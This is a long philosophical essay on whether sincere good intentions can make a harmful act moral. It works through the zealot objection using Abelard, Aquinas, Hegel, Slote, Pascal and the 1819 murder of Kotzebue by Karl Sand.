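# Whether good intentions can make a harmful act moral, and the problem of sincere zealots

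## What are we asking when we ask whether a good motive makes a harmful act moral?

Whether good intentions can make a harmful act moral is an old question in ethics that also matters to criminal law and the history of religious and political violence. One common answer is that people act morally if they honestly believe their act will make the world better, whatever its results. The standard objection is that some inquisitors, assassins and mass murderers seem to have believed this about their own acts. Such people are zealots, who harm others in the sincere belief that a noble end requires it. Philosophers more often write about fanatics, and most use the word to mean extreme zealots, though they disagree about the exact definition.

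Much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous words. "Good intentions" can refer to what someone is trying to do, why they want to do it, or what they believe about it, and "moral" is even more ambiguous.

### Intention, motive and sincere belief

Suppose a man tells his friend Anna that he has stopped taking his heart medicine. She promises to tell nobody, but then tells his wife. Anna's intention is what she aims at, including the means she has chosen. She aims to get him back on the medicine by breaking her promise. Her motive is the desire or concern that leads her to form this intention, in this case affection for her friend. Her sincere belief is that telling his wife will keep him alive and that this makes it right to tell.

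Any of these can change while the others stay the same. Anna could form the same intention because she enjoys being the one who knows. She could form a different intention out of the same affection, such as keeping the secret and nagging him herself. And her belief could be false, because his doctor took him off the drug a week ago, without any change in what she wants or is trying to do.

Anna's case is a domestic version of one that a clergyman, J. Llewellyn Davies, put to John Stuart Mill. A man betrays a friend's trust because keeping it would fatally injure the friend. Davies asked whether a utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, must call this as much a crime as a betrayal from the meanest motive. He also imagined a tyrant who saves an enemy from drowning in order to torture him later. Mill replied in *Utilitarianism* that Davies had confused motive with intention. The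 morality of an act depends entirely on the intention, "what the agent wills to do". The motive is the feeling that makes the agent will it. If the motive doesn't change the act, it doesn't change the act's morality, though it greatly affects our opinion of the agent. The tyrant differs from an ordinary rescuer in intention as well as motive, since pulling the man out of the water is the first step of a longer and much worse act.

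Mill uses "motive" in nearly the same sense as Adams (1976) does in *Motive Utilitarianism*, where it means chiefly the wants and desires that give rise to actions. Anscombe (1957) pointed out in *Intention* that a motive need not involve a goal. "Because he killed my brother" gives a motive, revenge, and so does "out of friendship", but neither names something the agent hopes to bring about. She also rejected earlier writers' assumption that motives are causes, but the question about zealots does not seem to depend on whether she was right.

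The answer depends on how much "intention" covers. Jeremy Bentham, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, complained that people who call an intention good may be praising either the act's consequences or its motive. He distinguished kinds of intention using the death of William II of England, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot while hunting. If Tyrrel aimed at a stag but saw that he was just as likely to hit the king, he killed the king intentionally, but only "obliquely". If he killed the king to rob the body, the death was directly intentional, as a means to something else. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, preferred to call a consequence intended whenever the agent foresees it as certain or probable. T. M. Scanlon, in his part of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, separates a wide sense of "intention", which covers whatever people realise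 they are doing, from a narrow one, which covers only what they see as reasons for doing it.

The zealot's harm is usually intentional even in the narrow sense. An inquisitor who burns a heretic to save a town from heresy has chosen the burning as his means, just as the robber in Bentham's example chose the king's death. His noble end does not make the burning unintentional. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, explains the underlying idea that one action can fall under several descriptions and be intentional under more than one of them. The inquisitor is burning a man and, as he sees it, saving the town, and he can give his reason for each.

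### Four verdicts in one word

Someone who calls Anna's disclosure "moral" may be answering any of these questions:

1. Was the act permissible, that is, not morally wrong to do?
2. Is the agent blameworthy, or does she have an excuse even if the act was wrong?
3. Was the motive a good one?
4. Should the law leave the agent unpunished?

The answers can differ for a single act. Gibbard, in *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, imagines a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture purely for the good publicity. The tyrant does what morality demands, but for a shabby reason. Scanlon takes a similar case from Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which a doctor gives a dying patient a painkiller that will also end his life, and relishes the thought because she dislikes him. Her attitude is a serious fault, but if the drug is permissible treatment, it would be odd to make the patient wait in pain for a doctor with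 kinder feelings.

W. D. Ross distinguished the first question from the third in 1930, using the example of a man who pays a debt only because he fears the legal consequences of not paying. As Crisp explains in *The Right and the Morally Good*, Ross thought the man did what was right, which means roughly "what ought to be done", but that his act was not morally good because it did not come from a good motive. Ross argued that people cannot summon up a motive at a moment's notice; at most they can cultivate it for another day. Since "ought" implies "can", nobody can have a duty to act here and now from a good motive, so being a duty must be different from being morally good. In a passage that Orsi quotes in *David Ross, Ideal Utilitarianism, and the Intrinsic Value of Acts*, Ross still held that whatever value an action has in itself comes from its motive, and none from its being right.

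In *Intentions and Moral Permissibility* (2012), S. Matthew Liao defends the principle that a bad intention can sometimes make an otherwise permissible act impermissible. He argues that confounding factors undermine the cases that Thomson, Scanlon and others have used against it. Even if he is right, it would take a further argument to show that a good intention can make an otherwise impermissible act permissible.

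### St Crispin's leather

The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel gives the best short example in the *Philosophy of Right*. In it, St Crispin gives poor people shoes that he has made from stolen leather, which Hegel calls "moral but wrong and so inadmissible".

The story that Crispin stole the leather is probably false, though the example works just as well as philosophy without a real theft. In the legend told in Catholic Answers' *Crispin and Crispinian, Saints* (2019), he and Crispinian were missionaries in Roman Gaul who made shoes for a living and helped the poor out of their earnings. Goosen (1992), in *Van Afra tot de Zevenslapers*, adds that angels brought them the leather every night, and traces the theft to a German verse in which Crispin supplied ("stellte") the leather. People soon mistook the word for "stahl", stole.

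Hegel holds that an intention to secure anyone's welfare, one's own or other people's, cannot make a wrong action permissible. Yet he allows a starving man to steal bread. The man stands to lose his life and with it every right he has, while the baker loses one piece of property. Hegel thinks that in such immediate danger the man has a right to the bread and does not merely deserve mercy. The danger makes the difference, since the starving man steals for himself and his motive is, if anything, less generous than Crispin's. A utilitarian might disagree with Hegel and permit Crispin's theft of the leather too, because barefoot people gain far more from it than a tanner loses. That verdict would rest on the gains and losses, so it would stand even if Crispin had made the shoes out of vanity.

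Blame depends more on what Crispin knew and why he acted. Oedipus killed his father without knowing who he was, so according to Hegel, no one can accuse him of parricide. Crispin lacks that excuse because he knew the leather belonged to someone else, but he may still deserve less blame than a man who steals leather to sell it. Mill's remark about motives applies here, since stealing out of pity suggests a better habitual disposition than stealing out of greed, even when the thefts are otherwise the same.

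His motive was good, which is all "moral" means in Hegel's sentence. Hegel notes that people call an intention "moral" particularly when it aims at the welfare of others. "Moral but wrong" is therefore not a contradiction. Someone who says it answers the third question favourably and the first unfavourably.

Hegel would find Crispin legally guilty. He argues that legal responsibility cannot depend on what each individual believes is right, and that a court can consider only whether people were in a position to know what is legal. He treats pleas for a lighter punishment because of passion or drunkenness as matters for pardon, which is separate from legal judgment, and he would presumably treat a plea of pity the same way. A court could then convict Crispin and a king could pardon him without either correcting the other.

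### The sincerity test and the zealot objection

The popular view that sincerity redeems a harmful act can now take a more exact form, the sincerity test:

*For any person and any act, if the person sincerely believes, when acting, that the act will make the world better, then the act is moral.*

This is a sufficient condition, not a necessary one, so acts can also be moral on other grounds. The belief must be sincere, not a pose or a story the person partly knows is false, but it doesn't have to be true or rest on any evidence. The test also covers belief but not motive, which is probably an oversight. As it stands, a killing would pass if a hired killer thought the world would be better without his victim, even if he would have shot anyone for the fee. Supporters of the test can fix this by requiring that the person act *because of* the belief.

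The zealot objection runs as follows:

1. If a person sincerely believes that an act will make the world better, the act is moral. (The sincerity test.)
2. Some inquisitors, assassins and mass murderers sincerely believed that their killings would make the world better.
3. So those killings were moral. (From 1 and 2.)
4. Those killings were not moral.
5. So the sincerity test is false.

The reasoning is valid, so anyone who accepts steps 2 and 4 has to give up step 1. Because the test covers every person and every act, a single sincere killer is enough to refute it, and arguably an imaginary one would do. A historian might object to step 2, since people who kill for a cause are often also driven by career ambitions, grudges and fears. Doubts about how many zealots were sincere matter for estimating how much harm the test would do in practice, but they do not make the test true.

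The word "moral" has to keep the same meaning from step 1 to step 4, and the strength of the objection depends on which meaning that is. If it means "permissible", step 4 means that the killings were wrong, which few people will deny. If it means "blameless", step 4 means that the killers were to blame, which is still plausible but open to dispute where someone grew up knowing nothing else. If it means "well motivated", step 4 is even more doubtful, and the objection is much weaker. A defender under pressure may switch from the first meaning to one of the others without noticing.

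There are four main replies. The most direct is to accept the result, reject step 4, and hold that the sincere inquisitor acted permissibly. This is consistent, but it leaves the victims no grounds to complain that anyone wronged them, and few people have accepted it.

A second reply adds conditions to the test. It could require that the belief be reasonable or that the means stay within limits. Peter Abelard, the twelfth-century philosopher best known for locating morality in intention, required that the intention be as good as the agent thinks it is. These conditions exclude the zealot, but each makes sincerity less important. If the belief has to be true, for example, the agent's sincerity is no longer enough to make the act moral.

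One can also keep the test but apply it only to blame. On this view, the inquisitor did something terribly wrong but deserves less blame for it, or none. This seems the most promising of the four options, because excuses ordinarily depend on what people believed. But it gives up the original claim, which was that a good motive can make the act itself moral.

The last reply is that zealots do not have good motives, and that what really drives them is cruelty, vanity or a wish to belong, even when they talk of salvation or justice. This reply fails against the test as first stated, which requires only a sincere belief, because a cruel man can sincerely believe that his cruelty improves the world. The reply helps only if the test also requires a good motive, and its defenders must then explain what makes a motive good without simply counting the dead.

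### Mistakes about facts and mistakes about morality

The phrase "sincerely believes that the act will make the world better" does not distinguish between different kinds of belief. If Anna does not know that the doctor has stopped the prescription, she is mistaken about a fact. If she knows this but tells the wife anyway because she thinks that promises to sick people do not count, she has the facts right but does not know that the act is wrong, a condition philosophers call moral ignorance.

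There is a reasonable case that factual beliefs affect even the first verdict. The philosopher H. A. Prichard had persuaded Ross of this by 1939, and Ross explained why in a lecture, *The General Nature of What Is Right*. A driver coming out of a side road who cannot tell whether there is traffic on the main road surely ought to slow down. Yet if duties depended on the actual facts, a driver who then found the road empty would have to conclude that there had been no duty to slow down. Worse, nobody can be certain what an act will bring about, so on that view nobody could ever know that they had any particular duty. Ross concluded that what people ought to do depends on what they think about their situation. Although this resembles the sincerity test, it is more modest in the driver's case, because the duty depends on how likely the driver thinks a collision is, not on whether the driver thinks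 it matters if other people die in one.

We can tell which kind of mistake a zealot has made by asking whether the act would have been permissible if all the zealot's factual beliefs were true. Suppose a man kills the children of a neighbouring people because he believes their elders are planning a massacre. Even if the plot were real, the children would have had no part in it, so most people would say he was wrong about morality as well as about the plot. The inquisitor's mistake is harder to classify. If heresy did lead to endless torment, and one burning would save a thousand souls from it, some would say it was still wrong to burn a person alive for teaching a doctrine. Others would say the burning would then be right, so the inquisitor's only mistake was theological. How we classify the mistake therefore depends partly on which moral theory we hold.

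Still, zealots usually make both mistakes, because to act they must believe both that the harm will bring about some good and that this good entitles them to harm these people. The first belief alone will not move someone who regards such killings as out of bounds, and the second alone gives nobody a reason to start. Each belief also makes the other easier to accept. A man who places little value on his victims' lives will not ask for much proof that their deaths are useful, and one who is certain that catastrophe is near will find ordinary prohibitions petty. Words like "vermin" and "traitor" combine a factual claim with a licence to kill, so people who use them may never examine either.

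In a passage that Hegel quotes by way of Pascal, Aristotle distinguishes ignorance of the circumstances of an act from ignorance of what one ought to do. People who do not know the circumstances do not act willingly, and the deed does not count against them. But every wicked man is ignorant of what he ought to do, and that ignorance is what makes him wicked. On this view, Anna's false belief about the prescription may excuse her, but the zealot's belief that the killing was right does not excuse him. Many later philosophers have found this view of the zealot too harsh, since people do not choose the moral ideas they grow up with.

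## Can a good intention be enough to make an act good?

The best reason for thinking that a good intention is enough is that people do not choose how their acts turn out. In his *Ethics*, written in the 1130s, Peter Abelard imagines two men who each resolve to build houses for the poor. One builds them, but the other is robbed of his money before he can begin. Abelard thinks the robbery cannot have made the second man any worse. If it could, he argues, rich people would have a better chance of being good than poor people, because they can pay for more good works. Immanuel Kant made much the same point in 1785, when he wrote that a good will that achieved nothing through bad luck would still shine like a jewel.

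Both remarks rest on the idea that morality can judge people only on what is up to them. Money, weather and other people's behaviour are not up to them, and perhaps only their intentions ultimately are. So whatever makes an act morally good or bad must lie in the intention. This conclusion leads easily to the sincerity test, but Abelard rejected that test, even though he pressed the argument far.

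### Abelard on sin and outward acts

Heloise, Abelard's pupil and later his wife, had already written to him that the doer's disposition creates a sin, whatever comes of the deed. Abelard developed this into a theory that sin consists in contempt for God. The historian John Marenbon, quoted in Lex Christianorum's *Peter Abelard and Natural Law* (2010), explains that people show this contempt when they do, or intend to do, what they believe God forbids. So a man who eats meat on what he wrongly believes is a fast day has sinned, even though he broke no rule.

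More exactly, sin for Abelard lies in consent, which means giving oneself over to what one intends. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Abelard*, he takes an intention to include the agent's reasons, the effects she expects, her moral opinion of the act and her goal. This is much broader than Mill's use of the word, since it also includes the motive.

Abelard arrives at consent by elimination. Everything else that goes into a typical bad act, he argues, can be present without sin or missing from a sin:

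- **An inclination to evil.** Some people have a violent temper from birth, which is no sin unless they give in to it.
- **The desire to do the deed.** A servant flees from a master who is chasing him with a sword, and finally kills him to save his own life. He never wanted to kill anyone, but Abelard still holds him guilty because he consented to it.
- **Pleasure.** If captors chain a monk and force him to lie with women, he may feel pleasure without consenting to anything.
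- **The deed itself.** A man who honestly mistakes another woman for his wife does not sin by sleeping with her. A man who arranges to commit adultery does sin, even if the woman never arrives.

Abelard concludes that outward acts have no moral quality of their own. "In themselves, they are all indifferent", he writes in a dialogue that Lex Christianorum quotes. In *On Sin*, an excerpt from the *Ethics*, he explains that when people call an act good, they mean that it comes from a good intention. He compares this to the statement "Socrates is seated", which becomes false when Socrates stands up, although the statement itself stays the same. Similarly, a man may do the same thing on two occasions with different intentions, and people rightly call it good the first time and bad the second.

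Abelard's most famous example is of two men who hang the same criminal, one out of zeal for justice and the other out of hatred left over from an old feud. He says that both men do what is good to do and what justice demands, but that the first does it well and the second does it badly.

This example is less radical than it looks. If justice requires the hanging whatever the hangman feels, then "indifferent" cannot mean that what people do doesn't matter. Abelard needs some facts about what God commands and forbids, or people would have nothing to hold beliefs about. The example also shows only how a bad intention can spoil a deed that someone ought to do. Testing whether a good intention can redeem a deed that nobody ought to do would require a case in which the hanged man is innocent.

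Abelard describes a poor woman who has too few clothes to keep her baby warm. Out of pity she takes him into her own bed, falls asleep and smothers him. Abelard thinks she has committed no fault, but her bishop gives her a heavy penance to make other women more careful. Abelard accepts this because human judges have to consider how an example will affect others, while God looks only at the heart. The woman never meant to harm her child, so her case is easier than that of someone who kills on purpose and believes it is right.

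### The persecutors of Christ and the martyrs

Abelard's harder case comes from the New Testament, where Jesus warns his followers that people will kill them and think they are serving God. Abelard reports that some people consider an intention good whenever someone believes he is acting well and pleasing God. This view is almost the same as the sincerity test, and Abelard names the persecutors of the martyrs as people who would pass it.

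Peter Abelard argues that an intention must actually be good, not just seem good to the person who has it. If someone believes that his aim pleases God, he must be right about that. Otherwise unbelievers would do good works just as Christians do, since they are no less confident of pleasing God. Those who persecuted Christians believing that this pleased God were wrong, so their intention was not good, and neither was anything they did because of it.

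But Abelard also denies that they sinned in the strict sense. They acted for God's sake, so they can hardly have held God in contempt. He even says that they would have been more at fault if they had spared their victims against their own consciences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his verdicts on the crucifixion. Christ deserves praise because he consented to what he correctly believed would please God. Judas sinned because he betrayed a man he believed to be the messiah. The people who had Christ executed as a criminal were free of guilt because they thought God required it, but they did nothing good.

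Abelard himself raises the obvious objection that people who are not at fault need no forgiveness. Yet on the cross Christ prayed, "Father, forgive them, for they know not what they do", and the martyr Stephen asked God not to hold his stoning against his killers. Abelard answers in the *Ethics* that God can reasonably impose bodily suffering even on people without fault, so there was still a penalty to remit. In a passage that his accusers attributed to him, which appears in CCEL's *Note to the Following Treatise*, the prayer instead concerns the killers' earlier sins, which had blinded them to what they were doing. Neither answer is a natural reading of the words, but the second explains how people might deserve blame for a crime they committed in good faith.

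For Abelard, then, sincerity is enough to avoid guilt, but goodness also requires a true belief. His standard for guilt still differs from the sincerity test. If someone believes that a murder would make the world better but that God forbids it, and commits it anyway, Abelard would find him guilty.

The requirement that the belief be true is hard to reconcile with the argument from luck. A persecutor and an apostle may be equally zealous and take equal trouble to find out what God wants, yet only one of them gets it right. Abelard could reply that the persecutor's error doesn't make him worse and only prevents him from being good. But losing his money to robbers didn't prevent the other man from being good, and it is hard to see why being brought up with false beliefs should prevent the persecutor.

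The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Abelard would have appealed to natural law, the moral rules that people can discover without revelation and probably ought to know. Then the persecutor's mistake would be less like a robbery and more like a failure to look. Abelard's *Ethics* breaks off about a page into its book on doing well, and *Ethics* (2006), a chapter in the Cambridge companion to Abelard, finds a sustained moral theory in only one other work of his, a dialogue in which a philosopher, a Jew and a Christian argue about the path to ultimate happiness. That is partly why scholars still disagree about him. Bibliographia's *Bibliography on His Ethics and Moral Philosophy* includes an abstract in which Lily Abadal sums up the dispute as whether his ethics is "dangerously subjective or surprisingly absolutist". His ethics looks subjective about guilt but not about goodness.

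### What the council of Sens condemned

Bernard of Clairvaux, the most influential abbot of the age, led an attack on Abelard's teaching at a church council in Sens in May 1141 (older accounts say 1140). *Denzinger EN 712*, part of a standard collection of Catholic doctrinal texts, lists nineteen propositions that the council attributed to Abelard. Most concern the Trinity, Christ and grace, but a few are about ethics. One is that those who crucified Christ in ignorance did not sin, and that nothing done through ignorance is sin. Another is that "through work man becomes neither better nor worse". The nineteenth denies that action, will, desire or pleasure is a sin.

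Pope Innocent II condemned the list and the rest of Abelard's teachings, imposed perpetual silence on him as a heretic and excommunicated his followers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the council was assembled to confirm a decision its members had already made, so its verdict is poor evidence about his arguments. According to the Christian History Institute's *It Happened on May 25*, many of the propositions came from a work that Abelard said was not his, and others distorted his meaning. He complained to Bernard that even the devil quotes Scripture correctly when he misinterprets it.

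The charges about ethics were more accurate, but incomplete. The passage on works that CCEL prints adds that a person's will, good or evil, grows stronger as he acts. A man who commits murder may therefore end up worse than one who only plans it. The passage on ignorance is about people who act out of zeal with a clear conscience, which is much narrower than "whatever is done through ignorance". In a confession of faith from about this time, Abelard conceded that people are at fault for many things they do in ignorance, especially when they have neglected to learn what they needed to know.

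None of the nineteen propositions is about Abelard's requirement that a good intention really be as good as the agent thinks it is. The bishops objected that he excused the sincere persecutor, but they agreed with him that the persecutor's intention was bad, or at least not good, so they had no reason to object to that view.

### Aquinas on object, end and circumstances

Later theologians wanted to restore the moral importance of the deed. Peter Lombard, who wrote the standard theology textbook of the Middle Ages, answered Abelard by quoting Augustine at length to show that some kinds of act are bad in themselves. Around 1270, Thomas Aquinas worked out a theory of why this is so in the *Summa Theologiae* (first half of the second part, questions 18 to 20).

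Aquinas holds that every deliberate act has an object, an end and circumstances. The object is what the person does, described in morally relevant terms, such as using one's own property or taking someone else's. The end is her purpose, and the circumstances include when, where and how she acts. A defect in any of these makes the act bad. Giving alms to win admiration is bad because of its end. Giving away money that one's own children need for food would be bad because of the circumstances. Stealing in order to give alms is bad because of its object, even though its end is good.

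Abelard might reply that the theft is only the outward part of the act, and that God looks at the will. Aquinas answers this well by pointing out that the thief wills the theft as well as the almsgiving, since he chose to steal to get the money. His will is therefore not wholly good, even before he has stolen anything. Aquinas can agree with Abelard that moral goodness belongs above all to the will and still deny that a noble purpose is enough to make the will good.

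Aquinas also explains why a good end does not remove the wrong in a bad means. Fighting well leads by its nature to victory, so a soldier who fights well in order to win does one kind of thing. Stealing has no such connection with almsgiving, because people can give alms without stealing. Someone who steals to give alms does two moral kinds of thing at once, and the theft is still wrong. His own example is a man who steals in order to commit adultery and so does two wrongs in a single act.

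Aquinas agrees with Abelard on several points. He says that killing a man to serve justice and killing him to satisfy anger are morally different acts, though physically the same, as in the example of the two hangmen. He thinks some kinds of act, such as picking up a straw, are indifferent, but any particular deliberate act has an end that makes it good or bad. Someone who fails to carry out a good intention only because something prevents him is no worse morally for failing. But Aquinas gives more weight to consequences than Abelard does. He holds that bad consequences make an act worse if the agent foresees them, or if acts of that kind usually have them, even when he doesn't foresee them. The later doctrine of double effect complicates the claim about foreseen consequences.

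The theory's weak point is the object, because somebody has to decide what the act is. Elsewhere in the *Summa*, Aquinas says that taking another person's goods in urgent and obvious need is not really theft, and that one may also do it to help a neighbour in the same need. If St Crispin's poor were about to lose their feet to frostbite, Aquinas might well let him take the leather. The justification would be their need, which changes what kind of act it is, and not Crispin's pity.

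The inquisitor is a harder case for Aquinas's theory. Aquinas defended putting obstinate heretics to death, arguing that corrupting the faith is worse than forging money, a crime for which rulers executed people. On his view, the object of such an execution was the lawful punishment of a serious crime. His theory rules out the defence that the burning was wrong in itself but redeemed by its noble end. However, someone can accept the theory and still believe that the burning was never wrong. Aquinas would treat that belief, if false, as a mistaken conscience, which in his view binds people but does not always excuse them. To show that the belief is false, one has to argue about what may be done to heretics, and sorting acts into object, end and circumstances does not settle that.

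### Slote's motive-based theory

Another way to develop Abelard's idea is to look for goodness in what moves a person to act. King (2019), in *Abelard's Affective Intentionalism*, argues that Abelard himself took this view and thought that charity, the love of God and neighbour, makes people praiseworthy. On this reading, a hateful man with correct beliefs would deserve no praise.

The American philosopher Michael Slote defends a secular theory of this kind in *Morals from Motives* (2001). He calls it "agent-based" because it derives the moral status of acts from the motives and character of the people who do them. In one version, an act is right if it comes from a good motive such as benevolence or caring, or at least does not come from a bad one such as malice or indifference. Slote thinks benevolence is admirable in itself, even if it happens to do no good, whereas under Adams's motive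 utilitarianism, a motive's value depends on how useful it is.

Slote's view comes closer than Abelard's or Aquinas's to saying that a good motive can make an act right. It faces Ross's objection that nobody can summon a motive on demand, so nobody can have a duty to act from one. Slote replies that people can usually refrain from acting on a bad motive, even if they cannot replace it with a better one. A spiteful man, for example, can choose not to take revenge. This reply works less well when doing nothing would also be wrong. If the same man sees his enemy drowning and only a bad motive could move him to attempt a rescue, it would be strange to advise him against it.

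A more serious worry is that kind people can do terrible damage through ignorance. Slote answers that someone who doesn't bother to find out what others need is not really, or not fully, benevolent. Caring about people involves trying to find out who needs help and what would help them. A person who has made every effort to do this and acted carefully has done nothing morally wrong, however badly things turn out. If she made a mistake because she was not clever enough to see the truth, we may criticise her reasoning but not her morals.

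Slote's argument is convincing for careless do-gooders. Suppose a man brings peanut biscuits to a children's party without asking about allergies. If he says he only wanted to make the children happy, one can fairly answer that he wanted to be the person who brought the biscuits. Anyone whose main concern was the children would have asked. Slote needs no separate rule about checking the facts, because the failure to check is already evidence about the motive.

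The reply also gives a plausible result for some honest mistakes. In the 1950s the paediatrician Benjamin Spock advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, because he feared a baby lying on its back might choke on vomit. Later research showed that sleeping on the front greatly increases the risk of sudden infant death. Parents who followed the advice had asked an expert, which is about as much as love could have led them to do. They seem to have done nothing wrong, though it is harder to say whether Spock made enough effort.

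But their motive may not be the reason. A nanny who cares nothing for the baby might put him to bed in the same position because the book says so. She has the same information as the parents and does the same thing, so if they acted permissibly, she probably did too, though we would think less of her for not caring. On Slote's theory, she acts wrongly because she acts out of indifference. But she and the parents all have good reason to think the position safe, and that seems to be what makes it permissible for any of them to lay the baby down that way.

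Slote's reply is weakest against a zealot who has investigated carefully. Inquisitors questioned witnesses, kept records and consulted lawyers. Suppose one of them has studied everything he can, longs to save the town from damnation, and hopes fear of the fire will bring even the heretic to repent in time. He has made the effort Slote asks for. Slote could insist that nobody who really cared about the heretic would burn him. But the inquisitor would say he cares about the man's soul more than his body, and more facts of the kind he knows how to look for would not change his mind.

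Slote must either say that real benevolence includes a correct view of what is good for people and of what one may do to them for the sake of others, or accept that this inquisitor acted rightly. If he adds the requirement, the inquisitor's benevolence is not real, but only because his moral views are false, and the motive is no longer what makes acts right or wrong. This requirement is Abelard's demand that the intention be what the agent thinks it is, with benevolence in place of pleasing God.

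In later work Slote relies more on empathy, and counts an act as wrong if it reflects a lack of fully developed empathic concern for others. This helps, because a man who felt some of what the heretic felt would find it very hard to light the fire. But empathy can also make it hard to do something painful that the other person needs, as it would have for a surgeon operating before anaesthetics.

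## What follows if sincere conviction decides what is right?

Abelard, Aquinas and Slote all keep some standard that a sincere person can fail to meet. A simpler view would drop that standard and let the agent's conviction decide whether the act was right. Few philosophers have argued for this view outright, but a respected German theologian came close in 1819 when he defended a student who had murdered a playwright. Hegel's reply is probably the best-known attack on the view. He saw an early form of it in the Jesuit moralists whom Blaise Pascal had mocked more than 150 years before.

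### Pascal on directing the intention

Pascal wrote the *Provincial Letters* in 1656 and 1657 to defend his friends in a strict Catholic movement, the Jansenists, against the Jesuits. In the seventh letter, a Jesuit explains a method called "directing the intention". If a confessor cannot stop people from doing something forbidden, he can at least give them a permitted purpose for doing it. According to the Jesuit, the purity of the end then makes up for the fault in the means.

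The method was useful to gentlemen, whose honour required revenge while their religion prohibited it. The Jesuit explains that a man who has been slapped may not strike back for revenge, but may do so to avoid disgrace, with a sword if necessary. He also lets a man challenged to a duel go to the appointed field as if for a walk and defend himself if he is attacked there. A son may look forward to his father's death, provided he is thinking of the inheritance and does not hate his father.

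Pascal took these opinions from real books. The Jesuits complained, with some justice, that he chose the most lenient authors and left out their qualifications. But in 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned the opinion about the son, among many others.

The method has two faults. First, people cannot change their intentions just by reciting better ones. Anscombe wrote in *Intention* that it is "bosh" to think a little speech to oneself can settle what one intends. If the gentleman would be satisfied only after wounding the man who slapped him, he wants revenge, whatever he tells himself. Second, a real change of purpose may not help, because people also will the means they choose, as Aquinas said of the man who steals to give alms. Even if the gentleman cares only about his reputation, he still chooses to stab a man over a slap.

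Pascal's Jesuit does set one limit. He will have nothing to do with anyone who insists on doing evil purely for the sake of evil, but it is hard to think of anyone this would exclude.

### The murder of Kotzebue

On 23 March 1819 Karl Sand, a theology student from Jena, called on August von Kotzebue in Mannheim, stabbed him to death, then knelt and gave thanks to God. Kotzebue was one of the most popular German playwrights of his day. He also reported on literature for the Russian foreign ministry and mocked the new student fraternities in his weekly paper. The fraternities' members wanted a free and united Germany, and many of them also hated the French, the Russians and the Jews.

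German History in Documents and Images, an online collection of historical sources, records that Sand justified the killing by calling Kotzebue a spy for the tsar, a reactionary and an enemy of academic freedom. In a farewell letter to his family, he wrote that speeches and books achieved too little and only deeds could unite the country. He added that he would gladly have lived as a preacher. He was beheaded on 20 May 1820 in front of a large and sympathetic crowd.

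Karl Sand, the student who killed the writer August von Kotzebue in March 1819, seems to have been sincere. He expected to die, gained nothing, and gave up a life he wanted. He is therefore a better example for the zealot objection than most inquisitors, who were paid for their work. He was also badly mistaken about the facts. Kotzebue's death did nothing to unite Germany, and it gave the German governments a pretext for the Carlsbad Decrees of September 1819, which suppressed the student fraternities, tightened censorship and put a state overseer in every university.

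### What de Wette and Fries said

Wilhelm de Wette, a professor of theology in Berlin, wrote to Sand's mother to console her. *«Философия права» Гегеля и дело Коцебу* (Лагутина, 2025), a Russian article on Hegel and the murder, quotes the letter from a collection of documents that de Wette later published. De Wette conceded that the act went against the moral law and that a secular court should punish it. But he thought Sand should be judged only by his conviction and motives, not by the general law, because "each will be judged only by his faith". He also called the deed "a beautiful sign of the time".

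De Wette lost his professorship over the letter. In October 1819 he defended himself to his faculty in similar terms. He agreed that God's objective law came first, but said that people have to make it part of their own conviction, and that anyone assessing what they do must start from that conviction. The same collection contains the more sweeping maxim that if everyone acts on their best conviction, they will do what is best.

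Much of this is reasonable. De Wette admitted that the killing was wrong and that Sand deserved legal punishment, and he asked people to judge the man himself more gently. That alone would have been an excuse, and a kind one to offer a mother. But he also called the act beautiful, and so slipped from a claim about blame to a claim about the act. We can excuse a sleepwalker for breaking a window without admiring what he did. The maxim goes further still, since it implies that anyone who follows his conviction does the best thing, and therefore that Sand did.

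The maxim probably owed something to his teacher and friend Jakob Friedrich Fries, a philosopher at Jena. Fries thought Kant's moral law was only a formal rule and could not create real obligations. He proposed another: "Act as you are convinced that you ought to act." He called his view an ethic of convictions and contrasted it with an ethic of "dead works". In 1818 he ended an ethics textbook with an appeal to German students. He praised self-sacrifice and closed with verses about young men who would rather die than live when freedom is at stake.

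Historians disagree about how far Fries was responsible for the playwright's murder. Lagutina gives him a key part in forming the students' radical opinions. Sand read Fries's political novel enthusiastically, and told investigators that Fries had invited Sand's discussion club to his house about six times. None of this shows that Fries knew of the plan. Karl Follen, a young law lecturer in the same club, is a more likely influence. One former student recalled learning in those circles that rebellion, the killing of tyrants and other acts ordinarily called crimes were legitimate weapons when no others were left. But Fries's textbook also includes a command to respect the equal dignity of all rational beings, which surely rules out the murder.

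As advice, Fries's rule is hard to reject. People deciding what to do must ultimately rely on what seems right to them, and it would be odd to tell them to do what they think is wrong. But the rule cannot show which acts are right, because people on opposite sides can both follow it. Sand did what he was convinced he ought to do, and the judges who sentenced him to death presumably did too.

### Hegel on willing the good

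Hegel was teaching in Berlin when Sand murdered Kotzebue. Within about a month, his assistant, Friedrich Wilhelm Carové, wrote a short book presenting the murder as a necessary clash between self-interest, represented by Kotzebue, and freedom and love, represented by Sand. Hegel had little patience with this view. In a handwritten note, he called Sand a wretched fellow and asked who was entitled to judge whether another person deserved to live.

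Hegel's considered answer is section 140 of the *Philosophy of Right* (1820). He does not name Sand, de Wette or Fries there, but Buchetmann (2020) argues in *Die Ermordung Kotzebues und Hegels Philosophie des Rechts* that the section clearly grew out of the murder and the public response to it. Лагутина notes that Hegel owned de Wette's collection of documents. Hegel also describes a murderer, recognizably Sand, who gets rid of someone he regards as "wickedness incarnate" and believes he has done his share towards rooting out evil.

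Hegel observes that when people act on purpose, what they want always has a good side. A thief may want to feed the poor. A soldier who runs away from a battle may be thinking of his family. Even a man who murders for revenge satisfies his sense of justice. Nobody wills evil purely because it is evil, so Pascal's Jesuit would never need to turn anyone away.

Suppose that an act is good whenever the agent wills the good. "The good" is too general to guide action by itself, so each person has to decide what counts as good in each case. The thief can treat feeding the poor as the essential part of his act and the owner's loss as incidental. If his own view decides which part is essential, he has made the theft good. Hegel remarked that this takes only minimal intelligence, since anyone can find a good side to anything. In a lecture a year or two later, he observed that the villains in Kotzebue's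 own plays always mean well.

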